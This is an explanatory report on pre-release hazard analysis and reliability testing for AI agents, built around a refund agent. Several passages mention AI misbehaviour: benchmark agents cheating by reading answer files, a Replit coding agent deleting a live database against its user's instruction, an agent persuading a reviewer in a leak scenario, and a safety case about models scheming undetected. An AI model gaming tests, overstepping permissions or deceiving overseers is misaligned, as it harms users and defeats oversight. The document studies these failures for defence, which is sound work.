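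When the old and new data have no inputs in common, it is hard even to say what has changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of concept shift fail in this case, because they compare the right answers to the same input before and after the shift. It proposes matching each new input with similar old ones. This is sensible, but any prediction that relies on such matches assumes that similar inputs have similar answers. A request to cancel a subscription reads much like a request to cancel an order, but the subscriber may be owed a refund for only the unused months.

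Every training method relies on an assumption of this kind. Ordinary training assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, and each special method assumes that some particular relationship will stay the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say these assumptions can't be tested in advance and compare them to Newton's theory of gravity, which nobody could prove but people could keep using as long as it wasn't refuted. The analogy slightly overstates the support for machine learning's assumptions, because physicists had tested Newton's theory over a huge range of conditions, while a retailer may have only two years of orders to test against.

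Training can therefore support numerical claims about a model's performance in conditions that developers have sampled and, with group DRO, in mixtures of those conditions. Broader data and augmentation make success in other conditions more likely, but developers can't measure by how much until they have examples from them. When the retailer launches subscriptions, it can learn very little about how the agent will handle the new requests from test results on ordinary orders. The retailer should send subscription requests to staff, label a few hundred, and test the agent on those before letting it handle any alone. This works only if the system can identify subscription requests, which is a separate problem from answering them well.

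## How do developers look for hazards before release?

The retailer can send subscription requests to staff because it planned the subscriptions itself. To find problems it didn't anticipate, people have to work out before release how the system could cause harm. Engineers have two well-established methods for this. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the system's parts and traces the effects of each possible failure. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them.

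### Listing how each part can fail

In an FMEA, a team lists the parts of a system and every way they can imagine each part failing. For each failure, they record the effects, the likely causes, the signals that would reveal it, and the controls that would prevent or contain it. For example, the refund agent's order-lookup tool might time out. The agent could then rely on an order it looked up earlier in the conversation and refund the wrong item. A likely cause is a busy database during the holiday season, and the signal would be a rise in tool errors. As a control, the payment software could block refunds until a fresh lookup succeeds.

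Teams can't fix everything at once, so many of them score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. The result can mislead. If the timeout scores 3, 8 and 2, its product is 48. If disclosing a customer's address scores 9, 1 and 5, its product is 45, and the disclosure ranks below the timeout. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use a simpler measure, in which a violation is an action that breaks a safety rule:

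risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Most agent failures may be harmless, but some are catastrophic. A few hundred test runs may include none of the catastrophic ones, so the average can look reassuring. It is safer to review the most severe hazards separately, whatever their scores.

Pan and colleagues adapted FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels:

- *Technical component.* The model misreads a price, or the order database returns old data.
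- *Operational loop.* Each output looks plausible, but the agent's cycle of reading, planning and acting goes wrong. It picks the wrong tool, skips a check, retries without limit or hands over too late.
- *Agentic conduct.* The agent's actions exceed its authority or breach privacy, honesty or safety, as when it reads a stranger's order.
- *Network and governance.* Several agents, or the organisation around them, fail together. A fraud-checking agent might summarise a claim for the refund agent and leave out that the customer has made the same claim three times.

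One incident can involve all four levels. Their table of failures has twelve rows, four of which are condensed here.

| Failure | Level | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | New users, policies or documents | Errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitoring, targeted retesting, more cautious routing |
| Tool or environment failure | 1–2 | Timeouts, changed interfaces | Spikes in tool errors, tasks that take more steps | Health checks, automatic cut-offs for failing tools |
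| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Vague procedures, excess permissions, mistaken target, no way to undo | Actions outside the task, attempts to delete data or reach passwords | Minimal permissions, an independent check before each action, confirmation, reversal |
| Information lost between agents | 4 | Summaries and free-form messages | Key facts missing after a handover | Structured handovers with source excerpts, fewer handovers |

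The levels help a team choose a repair. Better training may stop an agent from misreading prices, but it is a poor fix for excess permissions. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. The boundaries between levels are debatable. Pan and colleagues class the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares as mainly a component failure, but it could equally count as a governance failure if nobody at the airline was checking the chatbot's answers against the fare rules.

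The scheme is also largely untested on agents. The paper's three case studies cover road tests of self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of how perception errors spread. None measures how many of an agent's failures such a table would catch.

### Working back from the losses

A system can go wrong even when no single part seems to fail. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. An FMEA can miss such a case because each row usually concerns one part. STPA grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which the parts work as designed but interact badly. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, which the retailer could apply to its refund agent as follows.

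**Losses and hazards.** A *loss* is an outcome the people affected find unacceptable. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests listing everyone the system affects, writing down what each of them values, and turning each value into its opposite. Customers value getting their money back and keeping their details private, and the retailer values not paying false claims. The losses are a customer not getting money they are due, a stranger getting a customer's address, and the retailer paying money it didn't owe. The team then lists the hazards that lead to these losses under the worst conditions, such as a valid claim that sits unpaid or a refund tool that will pay the same claim twice. They reverse each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system, such as that it must not pay the same claim twice.

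The team draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The support manager sets the refund policy and can switch the agent off. The agent sends commands to the refund tool, which returns confirmations or errors. The order database and the warehouse both report where each parcel is. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a *process model*, STPA's term for its picture of the situation. The agent's process model might be that order 1182 never arrived and that nobody has refunded it.

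An **unsafe control action** is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. For every command in the diagram, the team considers four ways a hazard could arise: the command is not given, it is given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) turns the answers into requirements with a template: the controller shall give the command in one context and shall not give it in another. For the command "issue a refund", the analysis might look like this.

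| Kind | Unsafe control action | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when due | A parcel never arrives, but the agent refuses a refund because the courier's record says "delivered" | When a customer disputes a delivery record, the system shall pay or pass the claim to staff within two days |
| Given when not due | The agent refunds an order twice | The refund tool shall reject any refund that takes the total above the order's price |
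| Wrong time | The agent pays after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge | The refund tool shall check for a reversal immediately before paying, and shall not pay if it finds one |
| Wrong order | The agent refunds an unshipped order before cancelling it, and the parcel still goes out | The refund tool shall pay for an unshipped order only after the warehouse confirms the cancellation |
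| Stopped too soon | During a recall of 1,000 kettles, the agent loses its connection after 600 refunds and never resumes | The system shall keep a list of unpaid buyers, resume from it, and alert staff if anyone is still on it after a day |
| Applied too long | The agent goes on giving recall refunds to buyers of later, sound kettles | The refund tool shall accept recall refunds only for listed orders and only until the recall's end date |

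A single refund has no meaningful duration, so the last two rows concern a series of refunds. Ordinary code in the refund tool can enforce most of the requirements. The first requirement is harder to enforce because only the model reads the message and can recognise that the customer disputes the delivery record. The retailer could put an "It never arrived" button on the order page and send those claims to staff without involving the model.

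**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the agent might issue a refund before the order is cancelled because the warehouse's software sends "cancellation received" as soon as the request comes in, and the agent treats this message as confirmation that the parcel has been stopped. If a worker has already loaded the parcel onto a van, the customer gets both the parcel and the money, even though every program worked as its makers intended. The requirement therefore has to specify exactly which message counts as confirmation.

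Doshi and colleagues extended the method from requirements to rules that software can check. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. The leak involves no attack, and a second model screening outgoing email might not flag the appointment's title as sensitive. The team turned their requirement to keep private details out of notifications into a ban on sending private data to anyone who isn't attending the event. They turned their requirement to notify everyone after a change into a rule that the agent must email each attendee immediately after every change.

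They then built a mathematical model of the agent's tools and searched it exhaustively for violations, up to a set number of steps. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other, but the team had not yet built the software to enforce them on a running agent. The guarantee also depends on private data being labeled correctly. Their most cautious option, a ban on sending any email after listing events, would seem to block the required notifications too, since the agent has to list events to find a clash.

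### What STPA has found so far

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to *frontier AI*, the most capable general models. Mylius found that the safety policies of companies developing these models describe workshops and discussions with experts, but no detailed, systematic method for identifying hazards. He tried the method on a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside its developer's company, looking for ways the agent could leak confidential work.

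The analysis produced several unsafe control actions for each command, and Mylius traced four of them to possible causes. Some were technical, such as a faulty reset that leaves information in the agent's memory and that nobody checks. Others involved people. The agent might persuade a reviewer to approve something suspicious, or staff might notice a leak but delay the shutdown because a project is urgent and they lack the authority to insist. An analysis of the model alone would probably miss the causes of a delayed shutdown.

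Mylius argues that addressing such causes would strengthen the safety case, but he compared his results with an outline that was never meant to be complete. He worked from a published description, without access to a real system, and says that other systematic methods might find the same problems. The study therefore gives good reason to run the trial he recommends inside a company, but it doesn't show how much better STPA is than a careful FMEA.

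Experience with ordinary software is more encouraging. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working only part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though that is a judgement made in hindsight. Google's reliability engineers have since adopted STPA for hazard analysis, according to an article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

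### Who can stop a release

Requirements do little good if a company can release the product without meeting them. A company that puts safety first has to decide who can block a release, which uses get extra review and what evidence the reviewers must see. Mylius's scenario of the delayed shutdown suggests that the person who can block a release shouldn't report to the launch manager. At the retailer, that person could ask for a test result for each row of the STPA table, such as a log showing that the refund tool rejected a second payment for the same order.

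Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a much larger process. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned product, and an automated system assigns the requirements the product must meet. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. It also conducted more than 450 reviews of *sensitive uses*, which it defines as those that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of these cases involved agents or other autonomous features. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, it prohibits uses in a "restricted" category.

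Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars in a user's work account, had a sensitive-use review because it can take actions. Reviewers and Microsoft's red team, which attacks products to find weaknesses, identified the main risks, including planted instructions and inaccurate work. The product team ran tests designed for those risks and made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had given permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. It describes the test results as "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures.

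Microsoft's chapter on release reviews doesn't give the number of products that reviewers blocked, delayed or changed, so the total of 2,500 reviews doesn't show how much they affected releases. The chapter also leaves unclear who makes the final decision when reviewers and a product team disagree. The case studies do describe some consequences. Developers of an image generator found that it might draw children when a prompt only implied them, so they tightened the filter and accepted that this would block some harmless pictures. Another team halts the deployment of a customer-support agent if its automated test scores are too low.

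For problems after release, Microsoft reports that its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. These figures don't measure how well the reviews work, because they also depend on how many people use the products and look for faults. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the standard audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log records and found no evidence of harm to customers.

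Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning before release. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months examining a published safety case for one of Google DeepMind's models. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, partly because this would take exceptional skill at avoiding detection. The reviewers countered that ordinary accidents can do serious damage without any concealment. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, and recommend that reviewers analyse the risks themselves and compare the results with the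 developer's. That comparison requires the developer's hazard analysis, which DeepMind had not published with the safety case.

### Letting a language model write the analysis

Both FMEA and STPA are tedious. STPA checks every command for four kinds of unsafe action, so a team analysing a system with 20 commands has 80 boxes to fill before it considers any causes. Many researchers have therefore tried giving the work to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates the four boxes for each command, and the model has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply.

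In a test, five models listed unsafe control actions for an automatic braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The most thorough model averaged 183 per system and the tersest 45. The slots can't close this gap, because a model gets slots only for the commands it includes in the control structure. A longer list may also contain padding. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar totals, so an engineer who reran a terse model could easily take this as a sign that its list was complete.

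*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects earlier results on the quality of hazard analyses written by AI models. In one study, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. A third study tested four models on a method used in chemical plants, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models are more capable than those in these studies and the five that Tetteh and colleagues compared, so current error rates are probably lower.

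Siddique mainly argues that an engineer who starts from a model's draft, even one without errors, tends to think in its categories and spend the time checking what is there instead of looking for what is missing. The engineer may also doubt any hazard missing from the draft, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may cut the time for the whole analysis. A draft for the refund agent might cover fraud and software faults thoroughly but leave out a violent former partner who asks where an order was delivered. A support worker who has taken such a call would be more likely to think of this hazard when starting without a draft.

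Siddique illustrates the effect with assumed numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and a model finds 65%. Working from the model's draft, the engineer is much less likely than usual to find a hazard the model missed. The four effects multiply that chance by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.68

or 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer writes a list first and then asks the model for gaps, the total comes to about 90%.

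Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these factors in safety work. The comparison also reduces the engineer's time only when the model goes first. If the same reduction is applied in both cases, the engineer-first total falls to about 67% and the advantage disappears. The closest evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This supports the general worry, although the consultants were not doing hazard analyses.

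It is still sensible for people to list hazards before reading the model's draft, provided managers leave enough time. Doing so takes little effort and preserves ideas they might miss after seeing the draft. The argument for it weakens as models improve. If a model found 95% of the hazards and Siddique's other numbers stayed the same, checking the model's draft would work better. But developers would need a complete list of a new system's hazards to measure that percentage.

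### Hazards nobody imagined

No method can supply a complete list of hazards. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before release that an analysis includes every failure that could lead to harm. Google says that STPA helps its engineers find "unknown unknowns", risks they didn't know about and weren't looking for. This is plausible for risks that come from new combinations of familiar parts. By going through the four kinds of unsafe action, the retailer's team might well find the refund that follows a bank reversal, even if nobody had thought of it. But the team can check only the people, programs and commands in its diagram.

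In the diagram for the refund agent, each customer is a person typing messages. But customers might start sending AI agents that reword a rejected claim hundreds of times until one version succeeds. Each payment could go to the right card, for no more than the order's price, and satisfy every requirement in the table. The team can add a requirement for this case only because someone has thought of it. A daily ceiling on refunds would limit the loss even if nobody had, which is why Hansson's argument about uncertainty supports such barriers. The team could then use incident records to see what to add to the diagram.

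## How is robustness tested before release?

With a list of hazards, the retailer knows what to test for. Providers often publish a single accuracy figure, the share of test tasks an agent completed when it tried each one once. A refund agent that scores 90% might have a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, in which case it would get a given task right five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Another agent with the same score might always succeed on nine kinds of task and always fail on the tenth, so it would get five out of five on 90% of tasks. The retailer can't tell which agent it has by trying each task once. It would much rather have the second, because it can identify the tenth kind of task and send it to staff.

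Testers repeat each task k times. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once, and *pass^k* is the share it completes every time. Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for several drafts and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits customer service, where two customers with the same claim should get the same answer. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they fall short.

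### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University measured more than repeated success. Kapoor and Narayanan had previously argued that safety is not a property of a model. The group studied how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge a system, and chose four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve measures, which they fixed before running any experiments so that the results couldn't influence the list.

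A Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Tau-bench simulates customer service at an airline. A program plays the customer, and the agent looks up bookings, changes them and issues refunds under a written policy. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26.

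Every model faced the tasks under several conditions:

- *Repetition.* The team ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Results still varied, partly because busy servers can carry out the same arithmetic in a different order and round it differently.
- *Rewording.* GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
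- *Tool faults.* Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout.
- *Changed formats.* Tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the agent also rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

The formula for outcome consistency uses p, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

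A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each, and succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second and never on the third. Its accuracy is 9 out of 15, or 60%, and its consistency is (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3, or 0.79. An agent that succeeds three times out of five on every task also has 60% accuracy, but its consistency is 0.04. The preprint used an earlier version of the formula that mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so consistency scores quoted from there are too low.

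Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without faults:

fault robustness = min( accuracy with faults / ordinary accuracy, 1 )

An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 76 when faults are introduced scores 0.95 (76 divided by 80). The same ratio measures how well an agent handles rewording and changed formats.

These scores deliberately exclude accuracy, so a weak model can do well on them. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the model, the oldest of the 15, completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency and 0.98 for robustness, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time. The researchers want developers to report accuracy alongside these scores, and a buyer should not accept the scores without it.

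### What two years of progress changed

Rabanser and colleagues calculated overall reliability as the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They found that over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

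The reliability gains look small partly because of the scale. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, gives the oldest model an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 80.0% and 0.85. The newest model's error rate is about a quarter of the oldest's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is about half. Reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw gains of 0.16 and 63 percentage points suggest.

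The separate measures are more useful to a buyer than the average. This table compares two of Google's cheaper, faster models, released in April 2025 and May 2026, using scores from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. AUC, the measure used in the sepsis studies, is here the chance that the agent was more confident on a task it completed than on one it failed.

| | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Tau-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tau-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
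|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Tolerance of tool faults | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of changed formats | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

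With five runs per task, a consistency of 0.84 means that between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks had mixed results. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but to take them in a different sequence. The sequence matters for a refund agent, which must cancel an unshipped order before refunding it.

Most models handled server errors but had more trouble with casual English. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. When the team reworded the questions, the models kept between 66% and 100%. Rewording generally reduced accuracy less on tau-bench, and the researchers suggest this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search, and later steps compound the mistake.

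Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases, since a model wrote them and can change the task by accident. In one of the paper's examples, from a style the main results did not use, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me", with the total still given as three. An airline agent could reasonably think these were hand luggage. A retailer that tests rewordings should have someone read a sample of them before using them.

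Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although most were still overconfident on tau-bench. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures, measured by AUC, improved somewhat on tau-bench overall but not on GAIA, where the most accurate of the 15 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the lowest AUC. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of them, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which refunds to check. This is a serious problem for any company that plans to use confidence to decide when the agent should hand over to a person.

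### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's safety score as 1 minus its risk, which they calculate as Pan and colleagues do, by multiplying the chance of a violation by the average severity. Violations include changing a booking without permission, charging the wrong amount and skipping an identity check, and each has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues left this score out of overall reliability because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, adding the safety score would raise its average. The researchers treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores are. A retailer would still need to look at the individual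 violations, because an agent that makes a minor slip on 4% of tasks could also score 0.99.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were mild or moderate. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Gemini 3.5 Flash committed no violations on 97% of the airline tasks, which is a good result for the benchmark. At the same rate, a company that handles 10,000 tasks a day would have violations in 300 of them.

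GPT-4o graded the violations, and the researchers acknowledge that using a model as a judge has reliability problems. The airline results come from only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models mean little. The team used only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, for each benchmark, and another scaffold could change the scores. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in a product that uses a higher setting. The study also left out deliberate attacks, which a refund agent will face.

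Before the final version, the team found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file the agents could open, folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The team blocked all three. They also found that every task with a certain type of spreadsheet had failed because of missing software, not because of the models. A retailer can make either mistake in its own tests, and reading some of the transcripts is a good way to catch both.

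Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have exposed several well-known failures before release, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had forbidden this. The argument relies on hindsight, since nobody applied the measures to that product beforehand. It is plausible for frequent faults, but if an agent deletes a database once in 5,000 tasks, a test with 130 runs, the number in one round of tau-bench, has less than a 3% chance of revealing the fault.

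### Would a more capable model make this unnecessary?

Unless a model is perfectly accurate, its accuracy doesn't show how reliable it is. Of two equally accurate models, one may fail on a fixed group of tasks, so the developer can fix those failures or exclude the tasks, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could correctly report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore accept that improving capability would be enough if it produced perfect accuracy, but they say current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

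They add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, so models will probably stay well short of perfect scores. This is less convincing for a company that needs a model for one fixed job, such as handling refund requests. That job doesn't get harder when the benchmarks do, and a future model may do it almost without error.

In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone when the stakes are high must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before their other properties stop mattering. At 10,000 tasks a day, that means between ten failures a day and one every ten days. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that accuracy, though they present this as a judgement that time will test.

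They also acknowledge that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years, which would weaken their position. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess, but two years of scores aren't enough to tell which projection is right.

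The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeed at half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute of human work a task requires, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks that take just over two minutes. Real agents may not follow this pattern, so a company needs to measure success on its own short tasks directly.

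The Princeton scores cover models only up to May 2026, and newer ones may do better. Most rows of the table above improved together with accuracy, which supports that possibility. But AUC on GAIA fell, and the study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. For now, a retailer has no good reason to assume that a more accurate model will also be steadier or better at recognising its own mistakes.

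How much this matters depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working without supervision. The retailer could let such an agent draft refunds for staff to approve, and require much better results before letting it issue refunds without approval.

### Causing failures on purpose

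*Fault injection* means deliberately making part of a system fail to see how the rest responds. In the Princeton test, 90% of the simulated faults were obvious: timeouts, server errors, lost connections and refusals because of too many requests. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

The faults were also milder than a 20% rate suggests. In the published code, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a failure only when all three retries fail, so the share of calls that fail for good is

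0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. On a task with ten calls, the agent has only a 19% chance of meeting any failure at all. It gets an incomplete, malformed or empty reply on about one call in 500. The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that agents can cope with occasional, obvious faults, but weak evidence about anything worse.

One of the worst faults for a refund agent is a timeout after the payment, when the money has gone out but the confirmation is lost and the agent tries again. The Princeton test doesn't cover this case, because its published code never runs a call that ends in a fault. The retailer should simulate timeouts both before and after the payment, and check that the refund tool rejects the second attempt.

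The system's hazard analysis supplies other faults to inject. The tester could give the system an old copy of an order, have the warehouse software confirm a cancellation before anyone has stopped the parcel, or cut the connection after 600 of 1,000 recall refunds. These tests should run in a copy of the system that can't move real money.

Testers also have to decide what counts as passing. If the order lookup fails, one agent might guess the order number and happen to issue the right refund, while another might stop and ask a member of staff. Pan and colleagues would fail the first agent because its reasoning was unsound, and pass the second. Under that rule, an agent that always asked for help would score well without doing any work, so the retailer also needs to report how often the agent hands over to staff.

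### Accelerated testing

Engineers test whether a part will last ten years by running it faster, hotter or under a heavier load than normal so that it fails sooner. Pan and colleagues list three ways to adapt such *accelerated testing* to AI: increasing the rate of use, making the inputs harder, and making the environment harsher. For the refund agent, the retailer could replay a month of conversations overnight, fill the test with contradictory or dishonest claims, and make the order database slow and unreliable.

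Harder inputs bring out more failures, but they also distort the failure rate. Suppose disputed deliveries make up 2% of real conversations. The retailer tests 1,000 disputes and 1,000 ordinary conversations, and sees 30 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. The failure rate in the test is 32 out of 2,000, or 1.6%. In normal use the agent would meet far fewer disputes, so the expected rate is

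0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.26%

This correction works because the retailer knows how common disputes are and used realistic ones. Correcting for an unrealistic environment is much harder. If one tool call in five fails during the test and one in 5,000 fails in normal use, the retailer needs to know how wrong refunds increase with the number of faults. Engineers who test electronics have formulas for how much heat speeds up wear, based on long experience with similar parts. No such experience exists for agents, and a thousand times as many faults could cause far more or far less than a thousand times as many wrong refunds. A harsh environment is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how often they will cause trouble.

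### How much 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the retailer fixes every fault it found, runs 300 new and realistic conversations, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass this test about one time in twenty, so a pass rules out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day.

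Roughly, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. To show that the agent fails no more than once a day, or once in 10,000 tasks, the retailer would need 30,000 clean runs. To support its claim that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 reveals another customer's address, it would need 300,000. If a single leak occurred during that test, it would need about 474,000 runs.

Software can simulate 300,000 conversations, but no team of people could check every transcript for leaks. If a model checks them instead and misses one leak in five, the retailer needs 375,000 conversations with no detected leaks to support the same claim.

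The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use, which is harder to arrange than a large number of runs. Suppose the 300 runs are 60 tasks with five runs each. If the agent always gives the same result on the same task, the repeats add nothing to the estimate of the overall failure rate, and the retailer has only 60 observations. These rule out failure rates above about 5%, or 500 failures a day. The repeats still help measure consistency, but to support a claim about the overall failure rate, the retailer should spend its budget on more varied conversations. The results won't cover kinds of conversation that the test left out, however many runs it includes.

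Other industries have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule above, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of test flights without such an error to show that it meets the target, so it has to rely heavily on analysing the design. The retailer can do something similar by moving its most important limits into ordinary code. A programmer can read the few lines that reject a refund above the order's price, work out what they do for every possible amount, and test the values on either side of the limit. This justifies far more confidence than 300 conversations in which the agent never tried to overpay.

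Test results can also become outdated when the system changes. Pan and colleagues say a company should record every change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow, and retest whatever it might affect. A retailer that edits its agent's instructions every week can't repeat 300,000 runs each time, but it could test only the hazards each edit might affect and save the full set of tests for a new model or tool.

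## Can a system recognise an input it was not built for?

The retailer wants staff to handle every subscription request until it has tested the agent on them. Software then has to recognise such a request when it arrives, ideally even if nobody has described it beforehand. *Out-of-distribution detection* does this with a score and a threshold. A function s gives each input x a number, which is higher for inputs that resemble the training data, and the system compares that number with a threshold τ:

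accept x if s(x) ≥ τ; otherwise flag it

Developers can set τ using familiar examples alone. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes a common choice, the value that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. If the retailer scores 1,000 past messages, it puts the threshold just above the 50th-lowest score. It can therefore decide in advance how many ordinary messages it will flag by mistake, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will catch, which depends on messages it doesn't have yet.

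### Four scores

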